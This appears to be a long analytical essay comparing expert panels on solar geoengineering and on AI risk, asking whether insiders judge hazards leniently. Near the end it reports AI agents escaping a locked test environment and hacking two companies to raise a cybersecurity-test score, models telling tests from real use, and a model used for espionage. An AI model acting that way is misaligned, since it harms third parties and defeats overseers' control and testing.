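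According to the Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009), the Earth absorbs an average of about 235 watts of sunlight per square metre, and doubling the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide would have a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre. Keeping out about 1.7% of the absorbed sunlight would therefore roughly offset this warming.

The particles would offset warming only on average. Rainfall and monsoons would not return to their old patterns, so some regions might end up worse off. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans. Somebody would have to keep replacing the particles, perhaps for centuries, and if they suddenly stopped, the warming the particles had masked would arrive very fast. The prospect of a cheap remedy might also weaken efforts to cut emissions.

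Most scientists who study solar geoengineering agree that using it now would be dangerous, and their immediate stake is in researching it. A panel's warning against deployment is therefore weak evidence about whether insiders are lenient. Each panel's views on research, especially outdoor experiments, and on who should oversee it are a better test.

### The Royal Society, 2009

The Royal Society's working group was a mixed panel of 12. John Shepherd, an Earth system scientist at Southampton, chaired it. David Keith, then at the University of Calgary, and Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution were leading researchers on solar geoengineering. Andrew Watson had worked on fertilising the ocean with iron so that plankton would take up more carbon. The others included three climate scientists, a population biologist, an international lawyer and the social scientist Steve Rayner. Unlike the Society's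 nanotechnology inquiry, the panel had no campaigner or consumer advocate. Greenpeace and ETC Group did send in evidence, and three outside specialists in ethics and social science attended a workshop.

The Society asked the panel to assess whether the methods would work, what side effects they might have, and what further research they required. The panel concluded that no method gave any reason to relax efforts to cut emissions. It thought governments should reflect sunlight only if they needed to limit temperatures quickly, and then only for a limited time and with "a clear and credible exit strategy". In the long run it preferred carbon removal, which involved fewer uncertainties and dealt with the cause of climate change.

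The panel was much more encouraging about research. It proposed that Britain spend about £10 million a year for ten years, and it wanted small and medium-sized field trials as well as better climate models. Under its proposals, the Royal Society and its scientific partners would write a voluntary code of practice, including a threshold below which experiments would need no regulation. The panel opposed large-scale research with effects across borders until governments had agreed on rules. Although it recommended field trials, it doubted that anyone could easily test sulphate particles on a limited scale without widespread environmental effects.

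### Asilomar again, 2010

In March 2010 more than 175 people from at least 15 countries met for five days at Asilomar, the conference centre where molecular biologists had met in 1975. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, they came from the social sciences, humanities, engineering and law as well as the natural sciences. Michael MacCracken, who chaired the scientific organising committee, said the purpose was to work out how scientists should conduct geoengineering research, not to compare methods. As might be expected from that purpose, the participants called for more research and for a broader discussion with governments and the public.

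The meeting's sponsor attracted more criticism than its conclusions did. The oceanographer Margaret Leinen ran the nonprofit Climate Response Fund, which hosted the meeting. Mother Jones' *Geoengineering for Fun and Profit (Asilomar Dispatch 4)* (2010) reported that she had co-founded Climos, an ocean fertilisation company, and had been its chief scientific officer. Her son, Dan Whaley, was another founder. In ETC Group's *Carta abierta al Climate Response Fund* (2010), civil society organisations objected to private interests organising such a meeting.

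Some insiders were uneasy too. In *Joe Romm post and comment on attending the Asilomar meeting*, an email exchange, Caldeira and Leinen (2010) argued about the fund's motives. Caldeira objected that Leinen seemed to be using attendees' credibility to help her raise money for "poorly defined purposes", though he had no fundamental objection to what would happen at the meeting itself.

### The charge that a few researchers sat on every panel

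Two years later Caldeira himself faced questions about influence. In February 2012 a Guardian article, available in The Ecologist as *Bill Gates backs climate scientists lobbying for large-scale geoengineering*, examined eight major inquiries from the previous three years. It reported that Keith, Caldeira, Philip Rasch of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University had sat on seven of the panels.

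The article also reported that Bill Gates had given more than $4.6 million to a research fund run by Keith and Caldeira. Nearly half of the fund's spending so far had gone to their own research. They had put $300,000 from the fund towards three reviews of geoengineering, and had served on the review panels or given evidence to them. All three reviews strongly recommended more research on reflecting sunlight. Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, said that this "eco-clique" dominated virtually every inquiry.

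Keith called the concern legitimate but said a few voices no longer dominated, as countries such as India and China had become involved. Caldeira replied that every scientist has a conflict of interest, because "we would all like to see more resources" for the things we find interesting. He argued that more public funding would dilute his influence, and he promised to give away any proceeds from using his patents to alter the climate. Rasch denied having a conflict and said he did not work with for-profit companies, but the article cited a financial statement in which he had declared work for Intellectual Ventures, a private company that Gates partly owned.

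This evidence shows that the panels shared members, but not that the overlap changed their conclusions. Panels on a new subject need people who understand it, and in 2009 there were few. Still, the shared membership means that the seven panels did not provide seven independent opinions. The later reviews of mirror life were also less independent than they looked.

The commercial interests were also less straightforward than the charge suggested. Keith's company, Carbon Engineering, was developing machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, so it stood to gain little from reflecting sunlight. The 2009 panel, which included Keith, had ranked such machines among the most promising ways of removing carbon. That ranking was a stronger basis for alleging a possible financial conflict, although the panel had a good reason for it, since the machines disturb natural systems less than most of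 the alternatives.

The criticism continued after the early panels. A letter to *Science*, posted on the Climate Social Science Network's website, complained that white male scientists from the Global North, funded by technology billionaires and elite philanthropy, still dominated advocacy for geoengineering research.

### The American academies, 2015 and 2021

The next large review, the National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015), tested Keith's claim that things had changed. A committee of 16 wrote it under Marcia McNutt, a geophysicist. Keith was not a member, but Caldeira, Morgan and Rasch were. So was Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate physicist who publicly called the idea of climate hacking "barking mad" the month the report came out.

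The committee advised against reflecting sunlight to alter the climate at that time, but it recommended a research programme, favouring work that would also improve basic climate science. It thought some small field experiments might help, and wanted a serious public discussion about how to govern them. Pierrehumbert and the researchers he criticised could all sign this, because one can support research into a technology to find out how bad it is.

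The membership had changed further by 2021, when none of the four scientists in the Guardian's count sat on the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight*. Several members did study solar geoengineering, but others specialized in law, ethics and public policy. One member, Peter Frumhoff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had written about the social responsibilities of geoengineering researchers. The committee had to develop a research agenda across many disciplines and recommend how to govern the research. The broader membership suited this task, because the 2015 committee had worried about focusing too heavily on physical climate modelling.

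The committee recommended spending $100–200 million on a research programme over five years. It would allow outdoor experiments that release particles only if they could provide important observations unavailable from models, laboratories or volcanic eruptions. It also wanted a public registry, a permit system and ways to end the programme if the results were bad. Ted Parson, a professor of environmental law, called the committee's report an important landmark in Parson, Corbett and colleagues (2021), *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance*.

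Replacing most of the familiar insiders thus led to more conditions on research, but did not change the view that it should continue. The remit assumed that research would continue, so this result supports only limited conclusions.

### SPICE: a balloon, a hose and five conditions

The academies endorsed small experiments in general terms. Two other panels had to consider particular ones.

The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project, or SPICE, grew out of a British research council event in March 2010, where scientists from different fields devised projects and competed for money. The team planned to float a tethered balloon a kilometre up and pump a few dozen litres of water through a hose, to help model a similar system at 20 km. The water would evaporate before it reached the ground. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* describes a strong consensus, including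 among outside observers, that the test was not particularly risky.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the project's main funder, added a "stage gate", a review that the project had to pass before the test. Phil Macnaghten, a sociologist, chaired the panel on 15 June 2011. The other members were the sociologist Brian Wynne; Duncan McLaren, a former head of Friends of the Earth Scotland; an atmospheric scientist; and an aerospace engineer. None belonged to the project. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, lists the five criteria and the results:

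| What the panel required | Result |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and its main risks are managed and acceptable | Passed |
| It complies with regulations | Passed |
| The team explains the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders | Pending |
| The team describes future uses and their effects, and will review them as information emerges | Pending |
| The team has ways to learn what the public and other interested groups think of those uses | Pending |

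The panel therefore reached a reassuring conclusion about the test's physical hazard but still delayed the test. The members were worried about where the research might lead. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* reports that one member had expected to review a geoengineering technology and was uncomfortable to find that the panel was judging only whether a balloon would stay up.

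Matt Watson, who led the project, and a member of the panel interpreted the official verdict, "pass pending", differently. Watson wrote the next day that the stage gate "was passed", subject to some further effort. The panel member had understood that the project would pass only if the extra work proved adequate. In September two universities and a research council announced that the test would take place within months. The funder postponed it later that month because the team had not done enough to discuss the effects or communicate with the public. More than 50 organisations signed a letter demanding an end to the project.

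In May 2012 the researchers cancelled the test themselves, pointing out that the funder had still not let them through the stage gate, according to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*. Cressey's *Canceled* also reported questions about an earlier patent application for some of the technology. None of the panel's five criteria had dealt with patents. The panel, which included two sociologists and a former campaigner, had considered the politics of the distant future but missed an ordinary conflict of interest.

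Macnaghten and a colleague admitted other faults. The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), a project participant's blog, quotes them as saying that the criteria should have existed before the project began, and that nobody should have announced a test date before the team had met the criteria. Watson found the review exhausting but fair and rigorous.

### SCoPEx: a committee that never gave its final answer

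Keith, by then at Harvard, and his colleague Frank Keutsch planned a more ambitious test. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, would release particles from a propelled balloon about 20 km up and measure how they behaved in the plume. Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) lists ten members, including specialists in law, politics and climate risk. None of the experimenters sat on the committee, but it was not entirely outside the field, because some members studied how to govern geoengineering.

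Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, describes its work in *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* on Legal Planet. Members reviewed finances, technical and scientific merit, legal compliance and engagement with society. Like the SPICE panel, the committee started late. The experimenters had already been planning for several years, so it could not influence early decisions. Critics accused Harvard of creating the committee to justify the project.

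The team wanted to test the balloon and its equipment in northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing any particles. The Keutsch Group noted that an estimated 300 or more stratospheric balloon flights had taken place in 2019 alone. But *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, argued that the technology risked catastrophic consequences. The committee recommended suspending any test flights in Sweden until it could consult the public, including Indigenous people. The Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard called off the June flight at the end of March.

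The consultation never happened. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the team suspended its work in August 2023, and Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. The committee therefore never gave a final verdict on whether to release the particles. In its closing statement, which Lockley (2024) circulated as *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, the committee asked Harvard to involve local communities before any future launch and to restore independent oversight if the research continued.

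The two committee leaders who wrote about the experience did not want the research to end. Talati (2024), in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, rejected claims that oversight was unnecessary or impossible, though she admitted that the team had not used all of the committee's guidance. Bedsworth worried about what other researchers would learn. She quoted one of the project's lead investigators as saying, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". If a review makes scientists more secretive, it probably increases the hazard it was meant to control.

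### Reviews since 2023

An independent expert panel convened by the United Nations Environment Programme concluded in February 2023 that large-scale deployment was unwarranted for now and unwise, but said this might change if countries continued to do too little about emissions. The panel called for more research, an international scientific review and global discussion of governance.

The European Commission asked two standing groups for advice, and both reported in December 2024. Its chief scientific advisers, none of whom worked on solar geoengineering, recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment and a global agreement not to deploy in the foreseeable future. They would allow research under strict ethical rules and reconsider the evidence every five to ten years. The Commission's ethics group also opposed deployment but did not seek to end research. The scientific advisers relied on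 an evidence review by a working group of European academies. Benjamin Sovacool, a member of the working group, wrote that about half of the review dealt with law, ethics, public acceptance and other non-technical matters (email forwarded in Tilmes, 2024, *Major new European National Academies report on solar geoengineering and climate protection*).

The Royal Society returned to the subject in November 2025, and its position had changed very little in 16 years. Keith Shine, a climate scientist who had sent evidence to the 2009 inquiry with colleagues at Reading, chaired the new group. The group warned that uncoordinated or regional schemes could make the climate worse in some places, and that no scheme could replace cuts in emissions. Shine did not think the technology was safe, but said its risks might one day seem smaller than those of unchecked warming.

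In September 2025 Martin Siegert of the University of Exeter and more than 40 colleagues, mostly polar scientists, reached a harsher judgment when they assessed five geoengineering proposals for the polar regions. These included releasing particles into the stratosphere, installing giant underwater curtains to keep warm water away from glaciers, and thickening or brightening sea ice. The group considered effectiveness, cost, environmental damage, governance and speed, and found that none of the five was feasible or responsible. It also argued that further research would divert limited time and money from cutting emissions.

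Supporters of research replied that the group had examined the dangers of intervening much more closely than the dangers of letting the ice melt. They were partly right, since a dangerous intervention may still do less harm than the melting. But that comparison matters only if the intervention would work, and the polar scientists were well qualified to judge whether anyone could anchor a curtain to an Antarctic seabed.

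Outdoor research regained a sponsor in May 2025, when Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments. Piers Forster, the climate scientist who chairs the committee overseeing the research, had led another project that came out of the same 2010 event as SPICE.

### Two questions, different panels

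Eight of the panels can be compared on whether anyone should deploy the technology and whether outdoor research should go ahead.

| Panel | Researchers from the field | Deployment | Outdoor research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society, 2009 | Several | Only as a temporary backup | Yes, at small and medium scale |
| Asilomar, 2010 | Many | Not its purpose | More research, with public discussion |
| US, 2015 | Several | Not now | Some small experiments |
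| US, 2021 | Several | Not recommended | Only if nothing else would do |
| SPICE panel, 2011 | None from the project | Not asked | Not until the team met three more conditions |
| SCoPEx committee, 2019–2024 | None from the project | Not asked | Not until after public engagement |
| EU scientific advisers, 2024 | None | Moratorium | Research allowed under strict rules |
| Polar scientists, 2025 | Few or none | No | No, a poor use of time and money |

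A panel's membership made almost no difference to its views on deployment. No panel wanted it soon, and insiders were as clear about this as outsiders. Views on outdoor research differed more with membership. Every panel with several of the field's researchers wanted the work to continue, while the bodies without them ranged from permissive to hostile.

The pattern is weaker than it looks. The polar scientists chose their own subject and colleagues, and people who doubted the proposals had more reason to join. The reviewers of SPICE and SCoPEx imposed conditions rather than bans, and the researchers themselves eventually cancelled both experiments. The reviewers were also judging a specific planned launch, with a date, neighbours and campaigners to consider. Any panel would find it easier to approve of small experiments in general than of one over a particular group of people.

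Much of the remaining disagreement is about what researchers can learn from small experiments. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes scientists who call it "fundamentally naive" to expect such experiments to settle the important questions, because ordinary variations in clouds and ocean currents would hide any effect on the climate. The same scientists warn that after ten years an identical injection of particles might cool the world by less than 1°C or by as much as 3°C. SCoPEx, however, was meant to study how particles behave in a plume, not to measure a change in the climate. Its results would improve the models that produce such wide estimates. Whether that improvement would justify the political risk is partly a technical question, and the people best able to answer that part are those who want to do the experiments.

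## AI, 2008–2017: the early expert panels

Some scientists have worried since at least the 1960s that people might build machines much more intelligent than themselves and lose control of them. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument in 1965. He argued that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularised the word "singularity" for the upheaval that might follow.

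Nobody had built such a machine when expert panels first considered the hazard, so they faced the same difficulty as the Royal Society's working group did with grey goo. Between 2008 and 2017, two panels made up mainly of AI researchers and one group of scientists from other fields were all reassuring about the hazard.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the first panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. Nearly all were AI researchers, such as Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning, and Andrew Ng, who later co-founded Google's deep learning group. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who also wrote philosophy, came closest to being an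 outsider.

The AAAI panel was made up of insiders. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out that nobody from machine ethics, their own small field, had attended its meeting. Machine ethics studies how to make automated systems behave morally, so there was an obvious case for including its researchers.

The panel's tasks included responding to concerns that people might lose control of computers and considering whether researchers needed guidelines. Members worked by email and telephone in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on control and the pace of progress, Milind Tambe the one on nearer-term disruption, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. Nineteen members then met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

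The chairs chose Asilomar partly as a tribute to the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, but they thought their own situation was much less urgent. The molecular biologists had met during a moratorium, after sudden advances, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which its researchers found somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman published the panel's findings in August 2009 as an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup on control suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It also wanted to educate people outside the field about the benefits of AI and turn attention to shorter-term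 problems.

The panel was reassuring about the likelihood of the hazard and proposed no restrictions, but it did not claim that existing methods of control were good enough. Its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems might behave would be valuable. Some also wanted researchers to define an "intelligence explosion" properly and work out how likely the different versions were.

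The chairs described loss of control as a lay concern popularised by science fiction. This was odd, because AAAI's own account of the panel's task cited Vinge and the statistician I. J. Good. It also made the concern easier to dismiss, because experts could seem to answer a popular anxiety by educating the public, without rebutting Good's argument. The chairs proposed sharing the scientists' rationale but never set it out. They wrote that members had reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but they didn't identify a flaw in those writings. The closest they came to giving a reason was their remark about slow progress.

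A final report seems never to have appeared. In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel still had only the chairs' report, slides from a 2009 briefing and a newspaper article.

When outsiders asked panel members about the findings, their answers were less reassuring than the published summary. Someone emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made progress in sharing its rationale. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally would not dismiss an AI "chain reaction" within the next few decades. "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen," he added. Horvitz told an interviewer that views had been mixed and that he had mixed feelings himself, though he thought an automated receptionist was about as likely to take over the world as a kite was to evolve into a 747.

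McAllester had chaired the subgroup that wanted to tell the public how comfortable scientists were. The AAAI panel published no minority report like Andrew Lewis's of 1975, so readers could not tell how much disagreement the word "overall" left out.

### Stanford's first report, 2016

Horvitz thought the panel's questions were too large for one study, so he persuaded Stanford to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which would convene a new panel every five years. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among 18 suggested topics and asked whether such outcomes were possible and what research would help. This was more open-minded than the 2009 summary. But he worried that public anxiety might slow or stop valuable research, and expected that delays in adopting AI would remain the bigger problem.

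Peter Stone, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first AI100 panel, which had 17 members. Most were AI researchers at universities or companies, according to the affiliations in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016). The exceptions included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo and the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian. The study's leaders later admitted that a rushed schedule had made the panel less diverse in discipline and geography than they would have liked.

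The panel was also not independent of its predecessor, the AAAI panel. Stone and four other members had served on the earlier panel, as had four of the seven people on the committee that wrote the new panel's remit. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence, as it was for the overlapping geoengineering panels.

The committee asked how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel dealt with extreme risks only briefly. AI100's *Overview* opens by dismissing the frightening machines of films and novels as fictional. The panel saw "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible" and no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". It thought machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future.

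Unlike the AAAI chairs, the Stanford panel gave a clear reason, which was that nobody had a general-purpose AI. Each system did a particular task, and each application took years of research and "a careful, unique construction". Stone and a colleague later explained that people wrongly expect a machine that can drive a car to also be able to fold laundry.

That was a good reason to think the threat was not imminent, but it hardly supported the claim that superhuman robots were "probably" impossible. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had co-founded an institute on extreme risks, called that claim controversial. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of AI's standard textbook, was not on the panel, although he was by then the field's best-known internal critic. He accepted that the threat was not imminent but questioned whether the panel had been too optimistic.

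The panel opposed regulating AI as a single category because the risks differed so much between uses, and warned that badly informed regulation could be "a tragic mistake". Even so, it thought society was spending too little on studying AI's social effects. It also wanted disinterested academics, government experts and journalists to be able to examine AI systems for fairness, security and privacy.

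In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who sat on both panels, went further and argued from a survey of AI researchers that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had not addressed the case for concern at all. His survey asked when such machines would arrive, so it could not show whether they would be safe.

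### JASON, 2017

JASON is a group of scientists, many of them physicists, who advise the US government, often on secret matters. Its members generally did not build AI or depend on it for their careers. If AI researchers were calm because they had a stake in the field, we would expect JASON's members to have been more worried.

The Defense Department paid for JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2017) because it wanted advice on what to invest in. JASON distinguished AI that performs specific tasks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could perform any task a human might do. It described AGI as a small research area that got far more attention than its size or success justified, and recommended only modest spending on AGI because it was not advancing rapidly.

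JASON was dismissive of extreme risks, writing that the supposed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the group argued that these threats came from dire predictions about AGI and did not match the areas where AI research was moving fastest. It also denied that semi-autonomous weapons were even a small step towards machines that set their own goals.

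But JASON was uneasy about existing AI technology. The Federation of American Scientists quoted JASON's description of deep neural networks as "almost unknowably intricate", with ways of failing that people had little intuition for. It was not clear that engineers could verify such systems by their usual methods, and JASON called this a serious issue, especially for lethal weapons.

The outsiders in JASON reached much the same conclusion as the AI researchers. This is some evidence against the idea that the researchers were reassuring because they had a stake in AI, but it is weaker than it looks, because JASON was reporting what most computer scientists thought, and Motherboard notes that its briefings came largely from academics. Michael Osterholm objected to the American biosecurity board's March 2012 meeting for the same reason.

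JASON seems to have described the researchers' opinion correctly. In 2015 Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* described those extremely concerned about superintelligence as an "extreme minority". The remit also mattered, because an investor has little reason to spend much time on a field that is not advancing, however dangerous it might become.

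Later in 2017, however, The Washington Times (2017) reported on a study of AI and national security that two AI experts had produced for Harvard's Belfer Center. The experts considered it "speculative but plausible" that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity's existence.

### What events have overtaken

By December 2026, most of the panels' reasons for reassurance no longer held. The Stanford panel had offered reassurance because each application needed its own system, but a single general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems and draft legal documents.

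JASON's main argument also turned out to be wrong. It had treated AGI as a small specialty, separate from the deep learning research it urged the Pentagon to fund. In June 2017, five months after the date on JASON's report, researchers at Google described the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. JASON was right that deep learning was advancing fastest but did not foresee that general-purpose systems would grow out of it.

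The AAAI panel doubted that computers would begin designing more intelligent successors. AI now writes most of the leading AI companies' code and does a growing share of their research. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual review by an investor in AI companies, lists "AI building AI" among the year's main developments. This is roughly how Good's argument for an intelligence explosion begins. The explosion itself has not happened, since people still direct the research and nobody has shown that progress would accelerate out of control without them. But progress is no longer slow enough to offer the reassurance that panel members took from it.

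The panels were badly wrong about timing, as far as their forecasts can be scored. None gave a probability for the extreme outcomes, and the AAAI panel gave no dates. The Stanford panel's 2016 claim about an "imminent" threat can still be correct, even though its description of specialised systems was out of date within a few years.

Whether the early panels were wrong about the hazard is a separate question. No large-scale loss of control has occurred, but that is only weak evidence of safety, because for most of the period no AI system could have caused one. Someone can still reasonably think the danger is small, but they need an argument about how people will control very capable machines. The early panels mostly argued instead that such machines were far away.

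The reasoning that nobody need worry about a technology because nobody is close to building it has held up so far for grey goo, but for AI it held up for about ten years. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 also thought the hazard was at least a decade away, but they saw the delay as a chance to prevent it. The AAAI panel did ask for research on verifying how systems behave, which would have been useful whenever advanced AI arrived, but its public message was mainly that people should worry about something else.

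### What held up

The panels did better on problems closer to their members' own work. In 2009 the AAAI panel warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI in malicious software that learned about its targets and acted in secret, though the chairs knew of no such attacks at the time. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

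The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, can be used to check two of the 2016 forecasts. It reports that driverless vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment but that robots still struggle in unstructured environments.

| Panel | Forecast or warning | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 2009 | Machines should be better able to explain their reasoning | Researchers still cannot fully explain how large models reach their answers |
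| AAAI, 2009 | Machines that seem to care about people could raise psychological problems | Many people have become attached to chatbots |
| Stanford, 2016 | Driverless transport will "soon be commonplace" | Common in some cities, but most drivers are still human |
| Stanford, 2016 | Robots will be limited to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future | Largely correct so far |
| JASON, 2017 | Neural networks will be hard to validate | They still are |

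The Stanford panel overestimated progress in self-driving cars and underestimated progress in general-purpose AI, so caution alone does not explain its errors. Its members expected faster progress in applications that companies were already developing, and did not expect a new kind of system.

### How members' views changed

Horvitz's account of the 2009 findings later changed. In his slides of December 2016, he listed "differences" over the rise of superintelligence, where the interim report had recorded overall scepticism. He also listed a warning, absent from the interim report, to be ready for a jump in machine learning's abilities. The slides may give a fairer picture of the discussion, given what he and McAllester had said in the meantime. But by then machine learning had already made such a jump, and people easily remember their past doubts as stronger than they were.

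Others, such as Ng, changed their views less. In 2023 he welcomed challenges to the idea that AI might cause human extinction, though he felt obliged to keep an open mind and arranged to talk to people who took the risk seriously.

The institutions changed their positions more than some of their members did. The report of AAAI's next presidential panel, AAAI (2025), has one chapter on ethics and safety and another on AGI. AI100's standing committee is now led by Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel. AI100's third report came out on 10 November 2026, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarises it as describing a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the new panel also concluded that the public had had little say and that scaling, the practice of improving AI by making models and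 their training larger, was hitting limits. Given what happened to the 2016 panel's view of general-purpose AI, the conclusion about scaling is not a good reason to be complacent.

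## AI, 2023–2026: developers' risk assessments and outside assessments

In 2009 the AAAI panel wanted to tell the public how comfortable AI researchers were, but by 2023 some of the field's most prominent researchers were warning of human extinction. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building some of the most capable models, also signed.

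The third prizewinner, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign and thought such fears were badly exaggerated. Practitioners had therefore split over the risk. The statement gave no probability and proposed no restriction, so a chief executive could easily sign it and continue training models.

### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a locked test environment. They reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its training.

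A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced models. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter in early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a supporting statement from OpenAI, which expected that the world would need to pace AI development at some point.

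Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Paul Berg's committee had gone further in 1974, when it asked molecular biologists to stop certain experiments at once. The AI employees had reason to turn to the government, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. But this also meant that signing required very little sacrifice, and a warning is more convincing when the person giving it sacrifices something. The companies employ many more people than signed, so the letter does not show what a typical employee thinks.

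### The regulatory capture argument

Some critics think insiders gain from warning about AI's dangers. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by hindering smaller competitors. He repeated the charge in late 2026, after Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

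The argument is plausible because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a start-up can, and a compulsory delay benefits whichever company is ahead when it begins. Warnings that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertise its power. Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models.

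Anthropic's other positions give the critics some support. Willison notes that the company did not sign a 2026 letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the output of a rival's. It denied ever advocating a ban on open-weights models, but cheap models that learn from Claude's answers compete with Claude.

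Amodei answered Sacks in 2025 by pointing out that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The 2026 proposal was also aimed at frontier companies, so the power to block training would apply to Anthropic too. Some of the people warning about AI's dangers don't sell models. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about them.

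The capture argument is a good reason to examine the details of any rule that a company proposes, but not to dismiss the hazard, because companies that call AI safe also have a financial interest. What people have found by examining AI systems therefore matters more than the companies' motives.

### Recent panels

AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research was made up of insiders, like its 2009 predecessor, but its tone was less reassuring. About two dozen AI researchers, led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, wrote that ethical and safety risks were becoming more urgent and that the technical and regulatory means of dealing with them were lacking. The panel's remit was research priorities, however, and it did not recommend halting work on general-purpose AI.

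The International AI Safety Report drew on a broader group. Bengio chaired about a hundred experts, many of them AI researchers, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. Their task was narrower, because the governments wanted a summary of the evidence on general-purpose AI, without policy recommendations. The January 2025 edition said that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely. The February 2026 edition judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause it but were improving in relevant ways. It also warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

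The United Nations created a third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members over American objections. They come from many disciplines and include the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Each year the panel must summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its summaries may inform policy but not prescribe it.

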